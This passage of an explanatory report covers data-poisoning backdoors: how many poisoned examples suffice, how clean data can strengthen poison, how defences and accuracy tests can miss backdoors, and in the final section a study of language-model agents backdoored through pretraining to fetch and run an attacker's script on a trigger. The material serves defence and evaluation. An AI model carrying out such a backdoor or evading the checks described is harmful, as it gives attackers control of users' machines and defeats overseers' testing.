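N is the total number of fine-tuning examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, while the formula depends on N only through its logarithm. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so this one should not be used far outside the range they tested.

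The trainer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers varied the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% went from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. If all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards could remove the backdoor. In the Pythia runs, further clean training weakened the backdoor slowly. The speed depended on how the researchers had distributed the poison, so backdoors that worked almost perfectly at first could differ in how long they lasted.

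Attackers may need more than 250 documents to implant other behaviours. Souly and colleagues tested simple ones, such as producing gibberish and switching languages, and left harder ones, such as harmful actions by AI agents, to future work. Their pretraining runs stopped at 13 billion parameters, and they did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the full process that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

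Another problem with using 250 as the target for comment spam is that nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. The poisoned documents behind that figure averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so it would take over 8,000 such comments to supply the same number of poisoned tokens.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in *Homeopathic Learning* in which clean data made the poison much stronger instead of diluting it.

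In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer everything in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of digits, so the training examples contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Extra training did not explain the change, because training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German.

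Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of working out which feature to blame. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears alongside a request for numbers. Training can attribute the German influence to either feature, and it tends to choose the request, which is the larger part of the input. Clean requests without the name, and without the German influence, rule that out and leave the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a simple model:

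L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behavior to the request and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many there are. This matches the German experiment, where replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions left the rate at 0%.

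The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is closer to the road-sign case. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The patch made the trained model label the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised that to 60.5%. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, so the clean images spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

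Adding clean data did not compensate for having too little poisoned data. With 100,000 clean number lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced some German, and 1,500 produced German 70% of the time. With 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones eventually weakened the backdoor, roughly when the average batch contained less than one poisoned list. One poisoned example per batch is unlikely to be a general minimum, because the backdoor survived below that level with 1,500 poisoned lists, and the 13-billion-parameter runs of Souly and colleagues had only about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

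Clarke and colleagues studied only the digit classifier and two small language models, and they did not test pretraining. Their results do not contradict the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining is nearly constant, since every training set there already contained plenty of clean text for contrast. But testing suspicious data by training on it alone can miss a backdoor. A contractor could train a trial model on one supplier's images, see nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after mixing them with other suppliers' images.

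### Rate, count or both

The evidence favours the count as the main unit. The comment experiments also support this, although the researchers reported rates. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at 0.001%. The rates differ tenfold, but the shifts were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. At 0.001%, the smaller model trained on a tenth as much poison and shifted by only 3.0 points. The models also differ in size, so this comparison supports the count but doesn't cleanly test it.

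A small percentage can be falsely reassuring because it represents more documents as a dataset grows. If less than 0.001% of a billion documents come from unverified sources, that could still be nearly 10,000 documents. The count also reflects the attacker's effort more closely than the percentage does, since an attacker has to create or post each example.

The rate still matters in some circumstances because it affects how many poisoned examples fall in each batch. If the trainer balances the classes, as Chen and colleagues did, the poison's share of its class matters too. A threshold measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another, so a user should record the count first, and beside it the total, the poison's share of the target class, the batch size and the learning rate.

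### Measuring the threshold by planting a harmless backdoor

No published figure will match the contractor's model, data and settings exactly. The contractor can measure its own threshold with a procedure from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, in which a team plants a harmless backdoor in test copies of its own model. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. Generate a random pattern that covers 5% of the picture, and choose a label for it.
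2. Stamp the pattern on a tiny share of a copy of the training set, and give those images the chosen label.
3. Train a model on the copy with the usual settings.
4. Stamp the pattern on all the validation images and count how often the model gives the chosen label.
5. Repeat with larger shares, for example from 0.001% to 1%, and find the share at which the success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

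Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this share the resistance point. They make the pattern large and easy to learn because the team does not know what trigger a real attacker would use. A smaller or subtler trigger should need more poisoned examples, so the resistance point is a practical lower limit on the share an attacker needs. An even larger pattern would need less poison, but an attacker who could use one could also fool an unpoisoned model by other means and would have no reason to poison the training data.

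The method requires no change to the training program, and it works even if the data already contain somebody else's backdoor. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 27 models to trace the curve, at 8 to 10 minutes each, so one graphics card could do the work in about four hours. Their results for five datasets, with the shares also converted into counts, were:

| Training set | Examples | Resistance point | As a count |
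|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |
| GLUE RTE (pairs of sentences) | 2,490 | 0.402% | 10 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 |
| CELEBA-Smile (faces) | 162,770 | 0.031% | 50 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 51 |

Across quite different tasks and models, the shares differ by a factor of 100 but the counts by only a factor of 17. The count still varies enough that a contractor should measure it rather than rely on someone else's figure.

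Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used the procedure to look for training settings that resist backdoors. They searched over settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of random noise in the labels, then tested the new settings against more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. The numbers below are counts of poisoned images at the resistance point.

| Backdoor | Usual settings | Resistant settings |
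|---|---|---|
| Large test pattern | 3 | 16 |
| Faint pattern, correct labels | 9 | 33 |
| One trigger, two different target labels | 27 | 72 |
| Single dot | 97 | 294 |
| Pattern that changes size and position | 128 | 388 |

The stronger clean-label attack in the second row reached its halfway point with only nine poisoned images, whereas Liu and colleagues poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of a class, in their clean-label attack.

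The resistant settings lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points. Raising the threshold for the test pattern about tenfold lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by more than 42. The loss can also be larger for some classes than others. When the researchers cut the "cat" class to 500 images, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats, because settings that keep a model from learning small groups of unusual examples also keep it from learning some legitimate ones.

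### The 500 road-sign images

CIFAR-10 is the same size as the firm's road-sign set, so it is a reasonable stand-in until the contractor makes its own measurement. The supplier's 500 poisoned images exceed every count in the table above, even those for the resistant settings. A sticker on a real sign is probably most like the pattern that changes size and position, which needed 128 images under the usual settings.

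The images will probably get into the training data, since the contractor bought them to use them. Routine quality checks might reject some, but they would have to remove about three-quarters of the 500 to leave 128. Against the clean-label attack, they would have to remove more than 98%.

The firm should therefore assume that 500 images are enough for a working backdoor, without concluding that one exists. At the resistance point, an attack works only about half as well as it could. Its success also depends heavily on the trigger, as Chen and colleagues found with different pairs of glasses. The contractor's settings may raise or lower the threshold. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their CIFAR-10 model for only 10 passes through the data and reached 89.3% accuracy. They note that longer training and larger models make backdoors easier to learn. The firm's classifier scored 96.2%, so its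 threshold could well be lower.

The firm could ask the contractor to retrain with more resistant settings. If that lowered the score by 2.8 points, as it did for the test pattern on CIFAR-10, the new model would score about 93.4% and fail the 95% acceptance test. The firm would have to lower its target to get a model harder to poison.

In practice the firm would not know that the number was 500. At best, it would know how many images each supplier delivered, and a cautious estimate has to treat a supplier's whole delivery as potentially hostile. Limiting each supplier's contribution would reduce that estimate, but the contractor would need at least 394 suppliers to keep each one below 128 images. An attacker could also get around the limit by selling under several names.

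## Listing what the user can inspect

The firm does not know the poison count, so it can learn about a backdoor only from what it can inspect. Researchers make very different assumptions about what that includes, so the firm should write down its own half of the threat model before it picks a method.

### The user's half of the threat model

| Holding | What the user can do with it | Does the sign firm have it? |
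|---|---|---|
| Query access | Run the acceptance test and try out suspected triggers | Yes |
| Weights | Follow an input through the network, search for triggers efficiently, alter the model | Yes |
| Validation set | Measure clean accuracy and see how the network responds to ordinary inputs | Yes, 1,000 images |
| Training data | Look for the poisoned examples themselves | No, the contractor keeps it |
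| Trusted reference model | Compare the delivered model with a clean one | No |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Narrow the search | Mostly, since there are only ten labels |
| Power to retrain | Drop suspect examples and start again | Only through the contractor |

Good figures on how often buyers have each of these are hard to find. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 AI practitioners, which found that access to training data and models was often constrained. The survey was meant to check whether researchers assume attackers have more access than they really do, so it is only indirect evidence about buyers.

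Every user can query the model, and someone who rents it through an online service may have no other access. A buyer that runs the model on its own machines also has the weights. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls this position "gray-box" if the buyer lacks the training data. Nearly 60% of the defences it covers start after training and are meant for a user roughly like the firm, who took no part in training but can analyse and modify the model.

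The user often has a small validation set as well. *BaDExpert* (2023), which proposes a detector for triggered inputs, points out that a finished model usually comes with an independent set of test examples. Training data is harder to get. A firm can at least ask its contractor for it, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository may have nobody to ask.

Of the things a user might be able to inspect, a trusted reference model is probably the rarest. It has to do the same job as the delivered model without having been trained on the same poisoned data. If the contractor trained another classifier on the same 50,000 images, it would probably have the same backdoor. The firm could train one on its own 1,000 images, but that model would be much less accurate, and most disagreements between the two would have nothing to do with a backdoor. Researchers can easily make clean reference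 models because they know which examples they poisoned and can leave them out. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a clean counterpart for each configuration in *ToxScreen*, their collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing detection methods.

The feared behaviour is easier to list for a classifier than for a language model. The sign classifier outputs one of ten labels, so it can mistake one class for another in 90 ways, and the firm could examine all of them. A language model can misbehave in far too many ways to list.

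### What researchers assume the user has

Four of the eight methods in the next table look for poisoned examples in a training set: *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024), *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) and *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Two others are meant to train a sound model on poisoned data: *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) and *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

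Only two rows, *ToxScreen* and *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), describe a user who has no training data. The second title describes the firm's problem exactly.

| Source | Clean examples | For ten classes and 50,000 training images | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex and colleagues | 250, guaranteed clean | 250 | Needed |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 per class | 100 | Needed |
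| Yang and colleagues | 30 per class | 300 | Needed |
| Tang and colleagues | 1% to 10% of the training set | 500 to 5,000 | Needed |
| Li and colleagues | 5% of the training set in early tests, without labels | 2,500 | Needed |
| Pu and colleagues | None | 0 | Needed |
| *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* | 5 to 100 per class | 50 to 1,000 | Not needed |
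| Hughes and colleagues | None, but about 150 test prompts | Does not apply | Not needed |

The firm's 1,000 images would be enough for most of these methods, but the firm could not use six of the eight without the training data. It would have to persuade the contractor to run those six or hand over the 50,000 images.

Methods that drop one requirement tend to rely more on another. Pu and colleagues need no clean examples, but their defender has the whole training set and trains the model. The method from Hughes and colleagues works without training data or a reference model, but the defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

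### Whether clean examples are too much to ask for

Hughes and colleagues argue that much earlier work gives the defender unrealistic advantages, such as some knowledge of the trigger, a clean model of the same family, or a curated and trusted dataset. They consider, for example, an outside auditor who checks a language model for secret loyalty to a particular person. The model may have been openly published without its training data, or the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. The auditor still knows what kind of behaviour would be alarming, so Hughes and colleagues give their defender that knowledge, along with the model's weights. Pu and colleagues also object to defences that need many clean examples, which they consider impractical in some real settings.

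A buyer could pay for clean examples. Alex and colleagues defend their 250 clean examples by arguing that trusted people could create them or pick them out by hand. This seems right for road signs, because most adults can tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, and one person spending a minute per image could check 1,000 images in about 17 hours.

The reply is weaker for a general-purpose language model, because a trusted set would have to cover a very wide range of requests, and competent people may disagree about the right answers. It also doesn't address the rest of the objection, since a few hundred checked examples cannot recover a deleted training set and are too few to train a good reference model.

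But the defender in *ToxScreen* also has some unrealistic advantages, and knowing the feared behaviour is a big one. One backdoor in the collection makes a model negative about a single famous person whenever that person comes up. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a defender would miss it unless they already suspected that person was the target. Their defender also needs suitable test prompts, which somebody has to write or choose.

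For the sign firm, then, a small clean set is a reasonable thing to assume, provided that the images really are clean.

### When the validation images come from the poisoned pool

Abad and colleagues say the literature typically assumes that the defender has a clean set of held-out examples, whatever else the defender lacks. Tang and colleagues expect the model provider to supply this set. But even an honest contractor could easily supply a contaminated one, because the cheapest way to make a validation set is to set aside a random part of the images bought for training. That part will contain about the same share of poison as the rest.

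Suppose the contractor had taken the firm's 1,000 images from a pool with a poison rate of 1%, and nobody had checked the labels. About 10 of them would show the attacker's sticker and have the false label "speed limit". The chance of drawing no poisoned images would be about 1 in 23,000.

Now take two models, one backdoored and one sound, that do equally well on clean images:

| | Backdoored model | Sound model |
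|---|---|---|
| Correct on 990 clean images | 946 | 946 |
| Marked correct on 10 poisoned images | 10 | 0 |
| Score | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Result with a 95% target | Pass | Fail |

The backdoored model answers "speed limit" for a stop sign with the sticker, which matches the false label, so the test counts the answer as correct. The sound model recognises the stop sign, but the test counts that answer as wrong, and the firm would therefore reject the better model.

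In general, the backdoored model's advantage is:

advantage = r × (s − e)

Here r is the share of poisoned images in the validation set, s is the attack success rate, and e is how often the sound model happens to give the attacker's label on those images. The advantage is largest when s is 1 and e is 0. It then equals r, which is one percentage point in this example. Even this small advantage can decide the outcome for a model close to the target.

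If someone corrects the ten labels, the backdoored model loses its advantage. It gets all ten images wrong and scores 94.6%, while the sound model gets nine or ten right and scores about 95.5%. A reviewer who finds a mislabelled image should keep it and report it, because several images with the same sticker and the same wrong label would be much stronger evidence of an attack than the accuracy score.

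Correcting labels does nothing against clean-label poisoning. An image of a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it already has the right label, and both models will usually classify it correctly, so their scores will hardly differ. The image can still do harm if the firm uses the validation set for anything besides measuring accuracy.

### How a few poisoned examples spoil a defence

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) took five well-known methods that rely on a clean set and added some bad examples to that set to test how much harm those examples can do.

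| Method and purpose | Measure | With a clean set | Bad examples added | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: find poisoned examples | Share found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD: tell backdoored models from sound ones | Detection score (guessing gets 50%) | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | Remaining attack success rate | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
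| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | Remaining attack success rate | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net: train despite false labels | Accuracy | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

The two tests of backdoor removal used 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, the same number as the firm has. Eight poisoned images were enough to undo most of I-BAU's benefit, and a random sample of 1,000 from a pool that is 1% poisoned would contain about ten.

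Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both stamp a trigger on some of the supposedly clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the model on them so that it stops connecting the trigger with the attacker's label. Training on any poisoned images in the set restores that connection. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images because it stamps fewer images, so the poisoned ones outweigh the stamped ones more easily.

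Some methods tolerate many more poisoned images in the clean set. Tang and colleagues' detector still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of that set were poisoned. It uses the set only to estimate how much images of the same class normally vary, and a modest number of poisoned ones may not change that estimate much.

### Collecting an independent set

Looking closely at the images is not enough to make a set clean. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting examples with changed labels but still missed many. People did little better than random selection when the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels correct. The automated tools that Zeng and colleagues compared were also unreliable, and several did worse than random selection against some attacks.

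The firm should therefore first ask the contractor where the 1,000 images came from and how they were chosen. If they came from the same suppliers as the training data, the firm should replace them. It could photograph signs itself or buy images from a source unconnected to those suppliers, then have its own staff label them. It should also keep the new images away from the contractor until the test is over, so they cannot end up in the training set by accident.

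As another source, *BaDExpert* suggests collecting inputs from the system in use and inspecting them by hand. For the firm, these would be pictures from its own cameras, which would closely resemble the images the classifier will receive. They are not automatically safe, because an attacker can put stickers on real signs. Using photographs from many places and dates would make it harder for one person to affect a large share of them.

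If independent images are unavailable, the contractor can try to extract a clean subset from the training data. Zeng and colleagues propose a tool for this. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also splits a poisoned dataset automatically and gives the part that looks clean to defences that normally require clean data. Splitting a tenth of the dataset worked about as well as having genuinely clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Splitting the whole dataset gave 50% more successful defences than that clean data did. The firm needs the training images to do this itself.

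### What 100 images per class can support

The firm has 100 images of each sign, which is more than enough for some detection methods. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* tested classifiers with 5,000 training images per class, as the firm's has, and 1,000 backdoor images in total. The method judged more than 80% of cases correctly with 10 clean images per class, and its accuracy levelled off above 25. Yang and colleagues, whose method needs the training data as well as clean images, tried between 3 and 50 clean images per class. Very small sets gave poor results, and the detection rate stopped improving much at about 30.

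Small sets of clean examples have worked for text too. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses them to choose among candidate models. On a two-class task, the method still chose models with low attack success rates when it had 20 examples per class instead of 50.

Detection takes more clean data if the model has many backdoors. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, Tang and colleagues' method began to miss affected classes once there were eight or more triggers. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, they needed 18% to handle triggers aimed at 21 of those classes. Published results may also overstate how well defences work in harder settings. Over 73% of the defences Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, which contains small pictures of handwritten digits. When they tried some of the methods on harder datasets and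 against stealthier attacks, the results were substantially worse than the published ones.

Removing a backdoor usually takes more clean data than detecting one. The firm's 1,000 images equal 2% of the training set, and published results near that level are mixed. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) compares five removal methods on CIFAR-10. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, three barely reduced the attack success rate. The other two reduced it considerably but also lowered clean accuracy, because they could not reconstruct the trigger well from so few clean images.

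*NT-ML* (2025) reports a similar pattern with clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, several defences failed against particular attacks, which still succeeded around 80% of the time. The defences did better with larger clean sets, and most of the worst results came from clean-label attacks.

One likely reason is that the clean images contain no trigger and the backdoored model already gets nearly all of them right. The loss on them is small, so further training barely changes the weights behind the backdoor. Training more aggressively changes those weights more, but with so few images it can also damage what the model learned properly.

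Removing a backdoor may still be possible with a small clean set. *Trap and Replace* (2022) reports success with 2.5% of the training images, or 1,250 at the firm's scale, although its method has to begin during training. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports that the size of the clean set made almost no difference to how well its method removed three kinds of backdoor. Both teams tested their own methods, so the firm should want independent results before relying on either.

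The largest requirement for clean data comes from *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which studies backdoors that can make a model assign an input to any class the attacker chooses. The researchers planted one with 2,000 poisoned images in ImageNet. They needed about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, to remove it completely by further training without losing too much accuracy. The same share of the firm's training set would be 20,000 images.

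The firm could go some way in that direction by checking another 1,500 images, which would bring the total to 5% of its training set and take about 25 hours at a minute each. Trainers with much larger datasets do not have that option. For one web-scale collection in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, checking just 1% would mean inspecting more than 78,000 images by hand.

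## Running the accuracy test and reading the result

Once the firm has an independent set of correctly labelled images, it can run the acceptance test. Gu and colleagues write the rule as:

accept the model if A(F, D) ≥ a*

F is the delivered model, D is the validation set, A(F, D) is the share of D that the model labels correctly, and a* is the target accuracy. The target can come from the user's knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trains in-house, or a contract with the trainer. The user cannot learn from any of these what an honestly trained copy of the same model would have scored.

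An attacker who wants the user to accept a backdoored model has to meet two conditions:

- The backdoored model passes the test: A(F_bad, D) ≥ a*.
- For every input x that contains the trigger, the backdoored model gives the attacker's label l(x), which differs from the label that an honestly trained model would give.

The attacker never sees D but doesn't need to. Passing requires only good performance on ordinary road signs, which an honest contractor is already working to provide. If no image in D contains the trigger, the two conditions apply to separate sets of images, so a model can meet both.

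### The original experiments

Because Gu and colleagues' attacker also ran the training, their results are a generous guide to what a data supplier could achieve.

They began with handwritten digits, which an honestly trained network labelled with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right-hand corner, and they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. The backdoored network then made slightly fewer errors on clean digits than the honestly trained one (0.48% against 0.50%) and still gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered digits.

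The road-sign experiments used 8,612 photographs in three classes. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers as triggers, each meant to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.3 |
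| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 93.7 |

The three models' overall average accuracy stayed close to the honestly trained model's, and the flower model's was higher. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker targeted, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points in all three. Gains on warning signs partly offset this loss in the averages. Some of this could be luck, since there was only one model per sticker, but a user can compare scores class by class without running another test.

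Whether a model passed the acceptance test would have depended on the accuracy target. A user who required 88% would have rejected the bomb model and accepted the other two. Gu and colleagues also trained a fourth model to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square was present. The same user would have rejected that model because its clean accuracy was 86.4%.

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

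Retraining the model for a related task did not make the accuracy test more informative. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from an American model without the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the first model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second scored 70.2%.

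### What 962 correct answers establish

The firm's classifier got 962 of 1,000 images right. Another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different count, so 96.2% is an estimate of the model's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, is about 94.8% to 97.2%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy about 95 times in 100.

The interval extends just below the firm's target of 95%, so even the narrow claim that the model is at least 95% accurate is a little uncertain. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would score 962 or better about 4% of the time. The chance of passing also changes quite gradually around the target:

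| True accuracy | Chance of at least 950 correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 93% | Under 1% |
| 94% | About 10% |
| 95% | A little over 50% |
| 96% | About 95% |

The estimates for single classes are much rougher, because the firm has only 100 images of each sign. If the model gets 96 of 100 stop signs right, the interval runs from about 90% to 98%. A 12-point fall in one class, like the one in Gu and colleagues' bomb model, would probably stand out, but a 3.6-point fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

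These calculations assume that the 1,000 images are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. The firm's test set has equal numbers of all ten signs, but real roads have far more of some than others. If the model is weakest on the most common sign, its accuracy on the road will be lower than 96.2%. The firm can correct for this by weighting the model's accuracy on each sign by how often that sign appears in the firm's own camera footage.

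### The chance of meeting the trigger by accident

The accuracy test can respond directly to a backdoor only if the validation set contains the trigger. Suppose a fraction q of ordinary inputs carry it, perhaps because the attacker chose a sticker that some real signs already have. The chance that n randomly chosen images include none is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of inputs with the trigger (q) | Chance that 1,000 images contain none | Images needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
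|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 23,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |
| 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

At one minute per image, checking 30,000 images would take 500 hours. The attacker chooses the trigger, so they can make q very small. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right-hand corner was dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. q was therefore zero in their dataset, and a random sample of clean digits of any size would not have contained the trigger.

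A triggered image in the validation set could still go unnoticed. One extra error would lower the firm's score from 962 to 961, or by 0.1 percentage points, and the model would still pass. The effect on the average follows from splitting the error rate in two:

overall error = (1 − q) × error on clean inputs + q × error on triggered inputs

If q is 1 in 10,000, raising the error on triggered inputs from 0% to 100% raises the overall error by only about 0.01 percentage points. An accuracy score, even one measured on millions of images, would hardly distinguish a model unaffected by the sticker from one that misclassifies every image that has it.

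The individual errors can be more informative than their total. The firm's model got 38 images wrong, and someone could look through them in less than an hour. Several errors with the same unusual object and wrong label would be worth investigating, as would a single confident mistake on an easy sign with a sticker. The firm could edit the sticker out of the image and run it again to see whether the answer changes.

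A changed answer would not prove a backdoor. The yellow square lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' honest model from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it made the signs harder to recognise. A backdoor should push answers towards the attacker's label more consistently than an ordinary obstruction does, although the random-label version would not show this pattern.

### The smallest fall in accuracy the test can detect

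A backdoor might also give itself away indirectly, by making the model slightly worse on clean images. To look for a fall of size d from a known baseline, the user needs roughly this many images:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the midpoint between the baseline and the lower accuracy. The number 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the baseline is 96.2% and the poison lowers it by half a point, p is 95.95% and n is about 9,600 images. Detecting a one-point fall takes about 2,500 images, and detecting a fall of a tenth of a point takes about 229,000.

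With its 1,000 images, the firm could reliably detect a fall in accuracy of a little over 1.6 points, but it would notice a half-point fall only about one time in five. The yellow square lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' model by 0.7 points, and the single pixel lowered accuracy by at most 0.17 points, so the firm would probably miss similar falls.

The firm also lacks the known baseline that the formula requires, because it has no clean reference model. Even two training runs on clean data usually differ slightly in accuracy, because the starting weights and the order of the images vary. If the firm could establish that its model was half a point worse than expected, poison would be only one of several possible explanations.

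The acceptance test therefore bounds the model's likely error only on inputs like those in the validation set. For the firm, those are clean photographs of ten kinds of sign. The model's error rate on stop signs with the attacker's sticker could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### A backdoored agent with normal benchmark scores

Much newer experiments show the same problem in language models that act on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn a written request into a command for the computer to run. The researchers belong to the AI company Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text and does not know the model's architecture or how the developer will train it afterwards. The attacker wants the agent to download a script from the attacker's website and run it whenever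 the trigger appears. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the planted command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned in the main experiments. They tried two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers, so the attacker would not have to place anything there.

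They also compared two ways of writing the poison. "Demonstrations" were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. "Declarations" stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical writing. One declaration was a note on a software change, mentioning that a certain path now sets off the command as part of an installation.

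Each model then went through three rounds of clean training. It learned from about 140,000 examples of good answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on 200 command-line tasks that a program could mark. This should have given the models plenty of opportunity to unlearn the attack.

The researchers measured success mainly by "Pass@32", which counts a test request as a success if the malicious command appears at least once in 32 runs. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table shows the results for declarations after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs. It also gives the success rate per attempt, which is closer to the attack success rates reported for classifiers.

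| Parameters | File path, Pass@32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The clean training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. Pass@32 for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after the first round, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before these rounds it averaged 30.2%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the raw model not having learned the format of the agent's conversations. Training the model as an agent made the backdoor easier to trigger, so a test of the raw model would have understated the danger.

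Demonstrations worked far less well; for the largest model, they reached 3.2% with file paths and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit learned from other conversations, but do little to correct a false belief learned from ordinary prose. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models could not be told apart from the unpoisoned one by their ordinary scores. On five standard multiple-choice benchmarks, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned average includes models trained on demonstrations, in which the attack hardly worked, so it is not ideal evidence about successful backdoors. The results for models trained on declarations are more convincing. After all the clean training, these models got the first part of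 the command right in 67.2% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. They produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. With 300 requests, differences this small could easily be chance.

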